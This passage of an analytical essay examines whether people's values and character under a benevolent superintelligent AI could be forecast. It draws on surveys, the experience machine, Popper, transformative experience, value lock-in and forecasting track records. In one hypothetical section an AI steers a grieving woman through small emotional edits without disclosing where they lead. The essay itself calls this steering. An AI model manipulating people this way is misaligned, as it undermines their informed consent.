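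These findings are compatible with the drug study. Someone who practises talking to strangers can see each improvement as their own achievement and can stop at any time, whereas improvement from a pill might seem less like their own achievement. The students also wanted to be calmer or better organised, as plenty of people already are. This suggests that if editing became easy, people might choose many of the same changes, and a population could become calmer and more alike without anyone planning it. The findings don't show a demand for new emotions or a different kind of mind.

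### Reversing the experience machine

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted, such as writing a great poem, while they floated in a tank. Most people say they would not plug in. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* gives refusal rates of 84% in one study and 71% in another. Many philosophers concluded that people value contact with reality as well as pleasure.

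Felipe De Brigard doubted this. In 2010 he asked students to imagine learning that they had been in such a machine all along and could either stay or return to their real lives. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, 54% of those told nothing about their real lives chose reality. Only 13% did so when told they would wake up in a maximum-security prison, and 50% when told they would wake up as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. If people cared mainly about reality, far more should have left the machine. De Brigard thought they were attached to the lives they had, real or not. This would be status quo bias, an unjustified preference for things to stay as they are.

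*Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013) discusses the experiment's weaknesses. Only 24 students answered the prison version. Another critic, Basil Smith, pointed out that people who left the machine would lose everyone they knew. Smith found that this could make status quo bias look stronger than it was, since people might stay for their friends and not simply because they were afraid of change.

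Weijers tried to remove the bias by asking students to advise a stranger called Boris. In one version, Boris had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, so neither was more familiar to him. In 2011, 60% of 124 students thought this Boris should connect to the machine, compared with 48% of 93 students who read a version without this history. When Weijers gave students Nozick's original question, only 16% chose the machine for themselves, though part of the difference comes from deciding for somebody else. Weijers concluded that the improved scenario gives no strong evidence for or against the view that only experiences matter to wellbeing.

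Many people also answer a different question from the one they are asked. In Weijers's study, about a third of those who refused Nozick's offer gave reasons the scenario rules out, such as that the machine might break down. Surveys about a Friendly AI would have the same problem, because people told that an AI reliably acts for human good may still worry about one that doesn't. That worry is sensible in real life, but it makes their answers hard to interpret.

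If De Brigard is even partly right, attachment to the familiar would delay changes under a Friendly AI at first, because most people might refuse a new way of life. The same attachment would later protect those changes, since most people who had grown up with them might refuse to give them up.

Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a different check for this bias in 2006. Their reversal test is to consider a change in the opposite direction. EA Forum's *Reversal test* distinguishes this from treating the proposed change as if it were already the status quo. A man might refuse a drug that would make him less jealous. If he would also refuse one that made him more jealous, he must think his present level is about right, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution and his upbringing had produced the best one. He may have a good reason to refuse both drugs, because his marriage has adapted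 to the way he is and a change in either direction could disturb it. That reason would carry less weight for someone about to start a new life.

### From curing cancer to constant pleasure

The surveys so far asked about one trait or one machine. In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, describes testing whether people would like a whole ideal society, by showing several written utopias to a few hundred people recruited online. None reached an average of 4 out of 5. The highest-scoring was a world in which advanced technology made everyone rich and people could do whatever they liked as long as they didn't interfere with others. A utopia centred on government did very badly, which surprised Karnofsky because most of the respondents were on the political left.

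People agreed much more about specific improvements. "No one goes hungry", "there is no violent conflict" and the absence of racial or sexual discrimination each scored at least 4.5. Respondents to a much larger survey also favoured a specific improvement. Anthropic commissioned a poll of 51,993 Americans in late 2025, and curing disease was their top hope for AI, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking*.

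Karnofsky thinks detailed utopias repel people because they sound dull, alien and the same for everybody. A world without conflict seems to leave nothing to hope for or joke about, and any particular way of life suits only some people. In *Visualizing Utopia* he therefore sets out a range instead of a single ideal:

| Version | What changes | What stays |
|---|---|---|
| Most conservative | Cancer disappears, then perhaps hunger, violence and other plain evils | Everything else |
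| Fairly conservative | Nobody has to work to live, and people make and enjoy far more ambitious art, games and science | Careers, rivalry, jealousy, romance, religion |
| Fairly radical | Nearly everyone also becomes much calmer, through meditation and similar practices | Most careers and pastimes |
| Most radical | Everyone feels the greatest possible pleasure all the time | Nothing in particular |

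He expects most readers to find each version either too timid or too strange. His fifth suggestion is a waiting room with a door to each of the four worlds. People choose a door and how they will reconsider their choice, for instance by returning to the room after ten years. They can also add worlds of their own design.

The range resembles the dispute about how much a Friendly AI would change. People agree most readily about the first row, which is as far as an AI that gave only emergency first aid would go. But they rated only the results, not the means of achieving them. Ending all violent conflict might require an AI that watched everyone, and some of the people who gave peace the highest rating would surely object to that. Removing obvious evils could also change more than the first row suggests. Karnofsky assumes that a world without cancer would otherwise be like this one, which is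 reasonable for cancer alone but much less reasonable for every disease at once.

### What experts and the public expect by 2035

The most detailed surveys of how AI may change human character come from Elon University. Between December 2024 and February 2025, its Imagining the Digital Future Center asked invited technology experts how AI would affect twelve human traits by 2035, and 301 answered. In July 2025 it asked 1,005 American adults the same questions. The table shows the percentages of each group who expected more negative than positive change, or the reverse. The rest expected an even mixture or little change, or weren't sure. The experts' figures come from the center's report on their survey, and the public's from its *Methodology and topline findings* (2025).

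| Trait | Experts: worse | Experts: better | Public: worse | Public: better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking deeply about complex ideas | 50 | 21 | 53 | 14 |
| Social and emotional intelligence | 50 | 14 | 55 | 9 |
| Confidence in one's own abilities | 48 | 16 | 43 | 17 |
| Trust in shared values and norms | 48 | 10 | 41 | 9 |
| Mental wellbeing | 45 | 14 | 42 | 12 |
| Empathy and moral judgement | 45 | 12 | 49 | 8 |
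| Ability to act independently | 44 | 29 | 49 | 11 |
| Identity, meaning and purpose | 39 | 18 | 42 | 9 |
| Thinking about one's own thinking | 36 | 27 | 53 | 10 |
| Curiosity and capacity to learn | 29 | 42 | 38 | 24 |
| Decisions and problem-solving | 30 | 40 | 48 | 16 |
| Innovative thinking and creativity | 30 | 39 | 45 | 17 |

The center wrote that most experts expected mostly negative change in nine of the traits, but in its own figures the share expecting this never exceeds 50% for any trait. Asked about the overall effect on being human, half the experts expected good and bad in fairly equal measure, 23% mostly bad and 16% mostly good. Among the public, 41% expected a fairly equal mix, 25% mostly bad and 9% mostly good, while 20% didn't know.

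About 61% of the experts and 52% of the public thought that people's capacities and behaviour would change in a deep or revolutionary way by 2035. Only 3% of the public expected no noticeable change. If these respondents are typical, few people think human life will stay much the same even over ten years.

The survey figures for the public are much better evidence of what a whole population thinks than the figures for experts are. In a probability sample, everyone in the population has a known chance of selection, so statisticians can work out how far the results are likely to be from the true figures. The polling firm SSRS recruited its panel mainly from randomly chosen addresses, and the margin of error was 3.5 percentage points. No complete list of AI experts exists from which to draw names at random, so the center chose whom to invite. Those who replied may have had stronger views than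 those who didn't, and nobody can say how far the 61% among these 301 people is from the figure for experts in general. *Research Methodology, Topline Findings and Acknowledgements* describes a similar canvass a year later, in which the center invited more than 4,000 people and encouraged them to pass on the link, and 386 took part.

In the later canvass, 82% of the experts expected AI to play a significantly larger part in daily life within ten years. Over half thought AI would come to influence, guide or control most or nearly all human activity and decisions. The experts were almost evenly split on how people would feel about this: 31% expected people to be more satisfied than dissatisfied, and 32% expected the reverse.

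The public has also remained worried. Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, surveyed 1,505 American adults in May 2026 and found that 69% thought AI would weaken bonds between people. When asked to choose between two statements, 64% agreed that AI would undermine people's sense of purpose by replacing them in most tasks, while 36% agreed that it would help people find greater purpose by freeing them from routine tasks.

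But chatbot users were more likely to say that AI had improved their critical thinking (42%) than that it had made it worse (8%), while 55% of all adults were not confident that people in general would keep their ability to think critically. Both views could be right if the harm comes later or falls mainly on others. Users may also overestimate how much they benefit, as students do when they enjoy learning with AI but don't learn more. And 39% of users said they were becoming too dependent on AI for answers.

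All these questions concern the AI people can expect by 2035, which is built by companies and may serve its owners better than its users. A Friendly AI would not manipulate people for profit, so some of the experts' fears would not apply to it, but others still would. Nell Watson, one of the experts, predicted AI companions so well suited to each person's needs that human relationships, with their compromises, might seem hardly worth the trouble.

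People may also be reluctant to let even a good AI help with the most personal questions. In Verasight's *Nearly half doubt a sense of purpose found with AI* (2026), a survey of 1,000 Americans, only 22% thought that a sense of purpose they had clarified with AI's help would still feel like theirs, and 45% thought it would not. Few respondents are likely to have tried this, so their answers are mostly guesses about an unfamiliar experience, as are refusals to enter Nozick's experience machine.

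### Accepting change one step at a time

The greatest weakness of all this evidence is that people judge distant changes from their present point of view. Karnofsky argues that societies try one change, see how it goes, and then consider the next, rather than choosing a utopia from a list. He shares Yudkowsky's view that the present would horrify people from the past, but thinks someone who had lived through every step might feel all right about it. In some circles, people now treat sex almost as casually as the characters do in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932), a novel meant as a warning. Yet people who prefer monogamy can still practise it, and Karnofsky considers the changes more good than bad overall.

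A series of acceptable steps can also lead somewhere that nobody would have agreed to go. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman's capacity for grief is 100. She will accept a reduction of up to 10 points from whatever her level is at the time, but would refuse a larger one. Over several years a Friendly AI offers her these changes:

| Change | Her reason for accepting | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|
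| 100 to 90 | She can't sleep after her mother's death | 10 |
| 90 to 80 | She dreads the anniversary | 20 |
| 80 to 70 | She wants to enjoy her friends' company again | 30 |
| 70 to 60 | She fears losing her father too | 40 |
| 60 to 50 | Her friends have done the same and find her gloomy | 50 |

She accepts all five. If the AI had offered at the start to halve her capacity for grief, she would have refused, perhaps because she thought she owed her mother more than that. A survey that year would have accurately recorded her refusal but not predicted what she later did.

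The result depends on where she measures from. If she had decided never to go more than 30 points below her original level, she would have stopped after the third change. People sometimes keep such limits, as when a recovering alcoholic refuses even one drink. Nobody has tested which rule people would follow when editing their emotions, so we can't tell from the surveys how far a series of small changes would go.

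Her approval at the end doesn't settle much, because the edits may have removed the part of her that would have objected. A Friendly AI that could foresee the fifth change could tell her about it before the first. If it didn't, it would be steering her. It could also give her a way back, like the return to Karnofsky's waiting room after ten years. But the woman who returned would have only half her old capacity for grief, and that would affect her judgment. To find out what the original woman thought, the AI would first have to restore that capacity, and she would have to mourn her mother again before she could answer.

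## Can such change be foreseen in principle?

Better surveys might help predict choices like those of the woman who halved her capacity for grief. But some philosophers and futurists argue that no amount of evidence would be enough, because the outcome depends on knowledge nobody has yet, on the choices of a smarter mind, or on preferences that the change itself would create.

### Knowledge nobody has yet

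The philosopher Karl Popper argued in 1957 that nobody can predict the course of history. *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post about his book *The Poverty of Historicism*, sets out the steps:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of human history.
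4. So no scientific theory of historical development can serve as a basis for prediction.
5. Historicism, the search for laws of history that would allow such predictions, therefore fails.

Popper thought step 2 was decisive. If a laboratory works out on Monday exactly what it will discover on Friday, it has already made the discovery. Popper later published a formal proof, using a technique he credited to Alan Turing, that no predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

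Popper also argued, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, that science mostly makes conditional predictions, of the form "if this happens, that will follow". Astronomers can predict an eclipse unconditionally because the solar system is isolated and its motions repeat, which is not true of any society. He distinguished laws, which hold everywhere, from trends, which can stop when conditions change.

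A Friendly AI would presumably bring much new knowledge, so these arguments seem to apply to it especially strongly. But Popper limited his conclusion to developments that depend on the growth of knowledge, and he accepted that social scientists could predict what would happen under given conditions. *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion*, an essay attacking the view that people should give priority to the far future, goes further and says he proved that humanity's future is unpredictable.

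Max Daniel of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had objected that climate policy is worth having even though it also depends on unforeseeable inventions. The essay replies that climate forecasts rest on physical laws, while forecasts about AI rest only on trends, which may not continue. Its example is a child who is one foot tall at age one and two feet tall at age two, but will not be fifty feet tall at fifty.

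That is a fair warning about trends, but climate projections also need assumptions about future emissions, which depend on politics and invention. Scientists therefore make a separate projection for each path that emissions might take. Forecasts about a Friendly AI could be conditional in the same way, for example "if nobody needs wages, the norm of earning a living will weaken", but nothing as reliable as physics links the condition to the outcome. The model of contraception and shame is an attempt at such a link, but the economists fitted it to changes that had already happened.

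The distinction between laws and trends also weakens the case for limited change. Music, jokes and mourning have survived every upheaval so far, but this is a trend, not a law. To rely on it, a forecaster would have to explain what keeps these things going and why a Friendly AI would leave those causes in place.

Step 3 claims more than the earlier steps support, because some outcomes depend little on the details of what people discover. When President Kennedy proposed in 1961 to put a man on the Moon within the decade, NASA had not yet chosen a method. Someone who expected success because of the money and effort would have been right without knowing how it would happen. Someone who reasoned the same way about cancer in 1971, when President Nixon greatly increased spending on research, would have been disappointed.

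A Friendly AI could not know its own future discoveries, because Popper's result about self-prediction would apply to it too. But it might already know what people will learn next year. At least where it already had the extra knowledge, it could estimate what people would want if they knew more, as coherent extrapolated volition requires. The AI might therefore foresee changes in people that nobody alive today can.

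### The choices of a smarter mind

The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge once tried to sell a story about a person of superhuman intelligence. The editor John W. Campbell rejected it, saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge wrote that writers of realistic science fiction hit an "opaque wall" when machines more intelligent than people entered the story.

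Yudkowsky used chess to explain the difficulty. Anyone who could predict exactly where a much stronger player would move could play equally well by making those moves. So a weak player facing the former world champion Garry Kasparov can't predict his moves. But the weak player can predict with great confidence that Kasparov will win.

Kasparov's chess moves are unpredictable in a different way from dice. A spectator might sensibly give each of three possible moves a one-in-three chance. But a machine that rolled a die every turn to choose among the spectator's three candidates would soon lose to a good opponent. The spectator can be unsure of each move and still be nearly certain of the result, because they know what Kasparov is trying to achieve and how good he is at it.

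The same reasoning supports some predictions about a Friendly AI. If people don't want to die of cancer, and the AI acts for their good and can prevent these deaths, they should stop dying of cancer. This prediction doesn't require knowing how the treatment would work.

The argument helps much less when the goal is "whatever people would want". Chess players know what checkmate is before the game starts, but an AI pursuing coherent extrapolated volition has to find out what its goal is. Someone who hears a passenger ask an excellent taxi driver for the airport can predict where the taxi will end up. If the passenger instead asks to go wherever they would most enjoy, the observer can predict only that the passenger will be pleased.

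Someone who predicts that people will get what they would want on reflection is in the second observer's position. The prediction may well be true, but no one can tell from it whether people will still be jealous. How much forecasters can infer about the outcome from a goal depends on how well they know what people would want on reflection. They know this fairly well for hunger and disease, but poorly for emotions that people have never been able to change.

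People would at first have ordinary minds, so what psychologists know about habit, envy and persuasion would be of some use in predicting how they would respond to the AI's offers. If people later made themselves much more intelligent, forecasters today could predict their choices no better than the AI's.

### Experiences that change what people want

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul raised a problem about predicting one's own preferences. Some experiences teach people things they could not have learned in any other way, such as what durian tastes like. Some also change what a person cares about most. Paul thinks having a child often does both.

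Her best-known example is an offer to become a vampire. Friends who have accepted say they love their new lives and would never go back, but they now have a vampire's tastes. Someone still deciding can't imagine what being a vampire would be like, and may not know whether to go by their current preferences or the ones they would acquire.

Paul's argument is about rational choice and is weaker against prediction. An outsider who had seen a hundred people become contented vampires could confidently predict that the next one would be contented too. Some of Paul's critics reply that people can also use such evidence to choose, as when a couple consider how parenthood has affected people like them. Paul objects that a person who relied only on other people's reports would be ignoring their own view of how they want to live.

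The first person to accept an entirely new emotion could not ask anyone what it was like. A Friendly AI might model that person's mind well enough to predict the result and could describe it, but the description would mean little to someone who had never felt the emotion. Later volunteers could ask people who had felt it, but those people might approve because the change had made them approve. If so, their approval would be weak evidence that the change was good, though it would reliably predict whether the next volunteer would approve.

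Paul suggests that people can choose according to whether they want to discover what the new life is like. If people chose this way under a Friendly AI, a survey asking how curious they were about that life might predict their choices better than one asking how happy they expected to be.

### If an AI kept values from changing

Values might also become easier to predict if they stopped changing. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual work people can, would make this possible. An institution run by such AI could preserve a detailed description of almost any set of values and pursue those values for millions or even trillions of years.

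Human institutions drift because their members die, forget and reinterpret the rules. Digital minds need not age, and an institution could keep exact copies of them. If members disputed what the founders had meant, the institution could restart a stored mind that understood the founders and ask it.

Copying protects information extremely well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an institution keeps ten copies of its founding values and that each has a 1% chance of damage in any year. At the end of each year it replaces damaged copies with sound ones, so it loses the values only if all ten are damaged in the same year. The chance of this is 0.01¹⁰, or one in 10²⁰. Over a trillion years, the total risk is about one in a hundred million.

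This assumes that the copies fail independently, but a war or a hidden software fault could ruin them all at once. Finnveden and colleagues argue that an institution without serious rivals could guard against most such threats. They claim only that lock-in would be feasible, not that it will happen.

Lock-in would make the far future more predictable for someone who knew which values the institution had locked in. Before then, the main uncertainty for forecasters would be who would choose the values and when. The introductory essay *Predicting what future people value* calls it unlikely that people's descendants will share today's values, and suggests that the most credible way for this to happen is a sudden lock-in soon after general AI arrives. People who expect limited change could cite this as a possible mechanism, though they might not welcome it.

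An AI could also lock in a rule that leaves open how people live. If it permanently guaranteed every adult the right to alter their own mind, forecasters could predict that the right would still exist in a million years, but they might still have no idea what people would be like by then.

### Mapping possible values

Some researchers try to map possible futures instead of predicting a single one. In *Axiological Futurism* (2021), the philosopher John Danaher proposed a systematic study of how human values could change. In his account, an axiology, or theory of what is good and bad, specifies which things are good, whose interests count, how these goods and beings rank, and whether people should maximise a good or only protect it. Values change when people add or drop a good, count the interests of more or fewer beings, or alter the ranking.

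Under a Friendly AI, people might stop valuing work for its own sake, begin to care about the welfare of machines, or rank honesty above loyalty. Danaher calls the full set of possible combinations of values "axiological possibility space". Researchers can explore it with history, comparisons between cultures, psychological experiments and computer models. He accepts Popper's criticisms of prediction and adds that people react to forecasts about themselves, so an appealing forecast may become more likely to come true. He thinks researchers might rule out some futures but could never narrow the possibilities down to one.

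Danaher also complains that people who study the risks of new technology often expect enormous technical change but hardly any change in values. As a first attempt to correct this, he places societies inside a triangle whose corners stand for reliance on individual, collective and artificial intelligence. Each corner has values that protect and encourage its kind of intelligence. A society near the individual corner, for instance, prizes self-reliance.

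A Friendly AI would seem to move a society towards the triangle's artificial corner, but it might need no protection from human values and might want people to remain self-reliant. The triangle was designed for the coming decades, and it is unclear whether it would still apply once an AI could decide how much people relied on the AI.

The space of possible values is so large that most of it is useless to a forecaster. Danaher's example is a society that recognises only one good, the pleasure of scratching one's knee. Hopster (2022), in *Future value change*, offers a test for excluding such cases. A realistic possibility must be compatible with what people already know and have some positive support, such as a plausible mechanism or a historical precedent. The table applies this test to four changes under a Friendly AI.

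| Possible change | Compatible with present knowledge? | Mechanism or precedent | Realistic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most people stop looking down on adults who don't earn a living | Yes | Nobody needs wages; disapproval of premarital sex faded once the risk fell | Yes |
| Some people choose permanent bliss | Yes | Drugs already produce intense pleasure, and some people organise their lives around them | Yes |
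| Everyone loses jealousy while romantic love stays exactly as it is | Doubtful | None known, and the two feelings may share machinery in the brain | Not on present evidence |
| Knee-scratching becomes the only good | Not strictly ruled out | None | No |

A realistic change may still be improbable. Hopster compares anticipating value change with climate science, where the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change once judged a collapse of the Gulf Stream this century "highly unlikely". He thinks such a collapse probably still counts as realistic, and it would do enough harm to deserve attention. When the aim is to guide decisions, he recommends looking first for the value changes that would be most harmful and then asking whether they are realistic.

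Hopster also criticises Danaher for drawing up a fairly fixed list of possible goods from existing philosophy, such as pleasure, knowledge and friendship. Sustainability became a widely held value only in the late 20th century, and chastity has lost much of its moral importance in Western countries. Hopster suggests studying the problems societies will face, because moral rules often develop in response to them. This approach might work less well for a society whose AI solved most of its problems before anyone had to adopt a new rule.

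His own test has a similar weakness. Someone who applied it in 1850 might have found neither a mechanism nor a precedent for sustainability becoming a central public value. The test is good at ruling out silly forecasts, but it can also rule out developments that nobody yet knows enough to explain.

The field has little demonstrated success so far. *Predicting what future people value* rejects the idea that future values must be either similar to today's or unpredictable. When a reader asked what progress researchers had made, its author mentioned some important considerations but claimed no successful predictions. In a later comment about worlds very different from ours, the author admitted becoming more sympathetic to a version of the idea the paper rejects. Forecasts about the distant future could hardly have come true yet, so nobody can tell which methods work.

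### How technology changes morals

A forecaster who can't predict what people will value might still know what tends to change their values. *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change* (Danaher and Sætra, 2023) identifies six ways technology changes what people believe is right or good. The last column of the table shows what each might look like under a Friendly AI.

| What technology changes | Past example | Possible example under a Friendly AI |
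|---|---|---|
| People's options | Ventilators kept bodies alive after the brain had stopped working, which led to a new definition of death | Copies of minds make people ask when someone has really died |
| The costs of a choice | Contraception made sex outside marriage less risky | A guaranteed living makes it less risky to leave a marriage |
| Whom people can relate to | Phones and the internet connected distant strangers | People count the AI as a friend |
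| What people expect of each other | Email led employers to expect quick replies | People expect their friends to be as patient as the AI |
| Who has power over whom | Car buyers who could compare prices online met more honest salespeople | Workers can leave a bad employer at once |
| How people see things | Ultrasound showed parents the fetus as a separate being | People feel an animal's pain directly |

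These mechanisms help us think of possible effects, but they often don't indicate which way an effect will go. Danaher and Sætra give the example of fake video and other false information, which make the truth harder to find. People might settle for reassuring beliefs, or they might value the truth more because it has become rare. Ultrasound images probably strengthened the views of people who already thought a fetus deserved protection, while others came to see it as a patient for whom doctors and parents must make decisions, including whether to end the pregnancy.

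Indirect effects are even harder to foresee. The economist Marina Adshade argues that contraception first made sex outside marriage more acceptable. Some people who then had sex outside marriage didn't use contraception, or it failed. As more of them had children, unmarried parenthood lost some of its stigma too. A forecaster who knew only that contraception prevents pregnancy would hardly have expected it to make unmarried parenthood more acceptable.

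Historical studies give some hope of foreseeing such change. *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs*, by Hopster and several colleagues, examines four episodes of radical moral change in which technology played a notable part. It finds many mechanisms but also some general patterns. *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change*, a reply to Danaher and Sætra, adds that moral concepts affect how a technology changes morals, and gives "brain death" as an example. This brings back Popper's difficulty. Before ventilators, hardly anyone needed the concept of brain death, and people living with a Friendly AI might judge one another by concepts nobody has invented yet.

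### Inventing a Weirdtopia

Yudkowsky's *Building Weirdtopia* (2009) offers an exercise for getting beyond familiar ideas. He observed that utopias and dystopias both confirm their author's existing moral views. A libertarian who imagines a utopia of free enterprise and a dystopia of endless regulation would feel vindicated by both. He therefore recommended writing down a utopia, a dystopia and a "Weirdtopia", which offends the author's present views but is arguably better than the utopia.

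His finished example was the society that keeps its science secret. He wrote utopias and dystopias for economics, sex, government, technology and the mind, but left the Weirdtopias for readers to fill in. One reader replied that his sexual utopia, in which nobody feels jealous any more, already seemed like a Weirdtopia.

The readers' answers show that abundance alone determines little about how people would live. One imagined a market so efficient that nobody has to work, yet people become more obsessed with status, work longer than ever and spend their earnings on better-looking virtual bodies. Another imagined a society that considers wealth decadent and expects people to live comfortably by their wits, with as few goods as possible.

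Both stories are coherent, and the exercise gives no way to tell which is more likely. But it can help forecasters who can imagine only one of them see that they have considered too few futures.

### What detail does to a forecast

A vivid story can also seem more probable than it is. Each added detail makes the story easier to picture but gives it another way to be wrong. If a forecast consists of five independent claims, each with an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

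People easily overlook that adding detail to a forecast can't make it more likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break. The second group gave a probability about three times as high, although its scenario couldn't happen without a break in relations.

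Consider a detailed forecast about life a century after a Friendly AI arrives:

1. The AI offers to edit the emotions of any adult who asks.
2. Most adults accept at least one edit.
3. The most popular edit reduces jealousy.
4. Most couples no longer expect sexual fidelity.
5. Most children grow up with more than two parents.

Someone who gave each of the five claims an 80% chance might feel confident about the whole story, but if the claims were independent, the chance that all five were true would be about 33%. The claims are connected, though, since jealousy edits would make the fourth more likely. Multiplying the figures still works if each 80% is the chance that a claim is true given that the earlier ones are. If the figures ignore the connections, the chance of all five could be anything from 0% to 80%.

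A broad forecast might say only that at least one of these five things will happen. The table compares the two, assuming independence.

| Chance of each claim | All five are true | At least one is true |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 99.97% |
| 30% | 0.2% | 83% |

Someone who gives each of these changes only a 30% chance should therefore still expect at least one of them. This is why the 2010 respondent who accepted immense change could reasonably reject the forecast of permanent bliss for everyone. But the broad forecast is more likely to be right only because it is less specific. For example, a couple couldn't use it to predict whether their grandchildren would consider fidelity normal or old-fashioned.

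"Most of human life will stay recognisable" is a broad forecast too, and it can come true in many ways. Suppose someone lists 20 familiar features of life, such as friendship, mourning and rivalry, and gives each a 95% chance of surviving. If the features are independent, the chance that all 20 survive is only 36%, but the chance that at least 15 survive is over 99.9%.

That confidence depends almost entirely on whether each feature's survival is independent of the others'. Friendship, mourning and rivalry have outlasted many separate changes in technology, law and religion, each of which affected some parts of life more than others. If people could edit their emotions, one technology could weaken all three at once. To judge whether most of the list would survive, a forecaster would have to estimate how likely people were to use that technology and how many of the 20 features depend on feelings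 they might choose to change.

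## How well people have forecast social and personal change

A forecaster who gives friendship a 95% chance of surviving deserves more trust if people who made similar forecasts in the past were usually right. Researchers have scored several sets of forecasts about social and personal change, but all of them concern smaller changes than a Friendly AI could bring. The scores therefore probably overstate how well people could forecast its effects.

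### Social scientists in the pandemic

Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the Forecasting Collaborative invited researchers to predict 12 measures of American life for each month from May 2020 to April 2021 (*Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, 2023). The measures included life satisfaction, political polarisation, support for the two main parties, and prejudice against black and Asian Americans. Every team received the same data for the previous 39 months and could use any method. 86 teams submitted 359 forecasts.

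The organisers compared the social scientists' forecasts with those of 802 members of the public and with three simple statistical methods. One used the historical average, one let the latest figure drift at random as it had in the past, and one extended a straight line. The social scientists clearly beat all three on only one measure, people's openly stated views about gender and careers. They did significantly better than the public on four measures and about as well on the other eight.

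To compare different measures, the organisers divided each forecast's average error by the amount that the measure had typically changed from one month to the next. For example, if support for a party usually moved by 2 points a month and a forecast was wrong by 6 points on average, it scored 3. A score above 1 means that the forecast's error was larger than the error from repeating last month's figure in calmer times. On average, the teams scored above 1 on nine of the 12 measures. That is a harsh standard for the first year of a pandemic, but a Friendly AI is unlikely to arrive in calmer conditions.

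A second tournament began in November 2020 and covered only six months. The social scientists beat all three simple methods on five measures, though on polarisation they did worse than the straight line. Having seen half a year of pandemic data helped more than the shorter period did. Among teams that entered both tournaments, the average score for the same six months fell from 2.54 to 1.99. The shorter period doesn't seem to explain the improvement, because in the first tournament, forecasts for the first six months were less accurate than those for the last six. Many measures had jumped when the pandemic began and then drifted back, while the forecasters had mostly expected recent figures to continue.

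Forecasts about life with a Friendly AI might improve in the same way once people had lived with one for a while, but by then it would be too late to use them in deciding whether to build it.

Teams that used past data were more accurate than those that relied on theory or intuition alone, and simple models beat complicated ones. Teams also did slightly better if a member had published research on the subject or had entered a forecasting tournament before. A team's confidence was unrelated to its accuracy.

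Predicting whether something will rise or fall should be easier than predicting by how much. Hutcherson, Sharpinskyi and colleagues (2023) tested this in *On the Accuracy, Media Representation, and Public Perception of Psychological Scientists’ Judgments*. In spring 2020, 717 scientists, about four fifths of them psychologists, predicted how American society would change. The table shows how many got the direction right for the changes on which the researchers could find good national data.

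| What the scientists predicted | Right after 6 months | Right after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | 89% | 9% |
| Political polarisation | 73% | no data |
| Trust in other people | 61% | no data |
| Charitable giving | 59% | 38% |
| Violent crime | 54% | 65% |
| Traditional values | 50% | no data |
| Concern about climate change | 42% | no data |
| Individualism | 35% | no data |
| Loneliness | 17% | 21% |
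| Life satisfaction | 13% | no data |
| Birth rate | no data | 54% |

On average, the scientists were right 50.5% of the time after six months, about the same as chance, and 35.1% of the time after a year. A sample of ordinary Americans did no worse. The one-year figure covers only five outcomes, and nearly everyone made the same guess on several of them. Most expected a lasting rise in depression, for instance, which was right in October but wrong the following spring. One or two different turns of events could therefore have made the figure much higher.

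In autumn 2020 the researchers also asked another 270 scientists how the same things had already changed over the previous six months, and the scientists were right only 51.9% of the time. They had lived through the changes and studied behaviour for a living, but still could not tell which way much of it had gone, so unforeseeable events were not the only reason for their difficulty. If a Friendly AI began to alter how much people trusted each other, people might need careful surveys to notice.

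### Thirty years and more

Most of the longer-range forecasts that researchers have scored are about technology. In 1967, the American futurist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations in *The Year 2000* that they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight experts to rate each prediction on a five-point scale. They judged about 45% to be accurate. The share was about 80% for computers and communication and less than half in every other field. Kahn and Wiener correctly predicted that businesses everywhere would use computers, but wrongly predicted that people would hibernate for months at a time.

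*The Year 2000* says its authors would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on its list of innovations. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, concludes that they were hugely overconfident, since only about half as many came true. He thinks it unlikely that they meant something weaker, because they listed less probable innovations separately.

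Albright's panel scored only the book's list of technologies, not its predictions about society. The economist John Kay (1998) makes a broader, informal judgement in *The future is not what it used to be*. He argues that anyone who in 1966 had extended past trends in materials, transport, medicines and lifestyles would have expected far more change than occurred, and that they would have expected too little only in electronics.

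A larger scoring exercise allows a rough comparison between forecasts of technology and forecasts of its social effects. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky describes how the consultancy Arb Research collected predictions from the non-fiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose these science fiction writers because they were famous for their stories, not for having been right. Arb classed some predictions as purely about what technology would do and others as about how it would interact with the economy or culture. The table covers predictions at least 30 years ahead and leaves out those that Arb found ambiguous. The last column is the total minus the purely technological predictions.

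| Writer | Right about technology itself | Right about its effects on the economy or culture |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
| Clarke | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
| Heinlein | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |
| All three | 110 of 216 (51%) | 61 of 173 (35%) |

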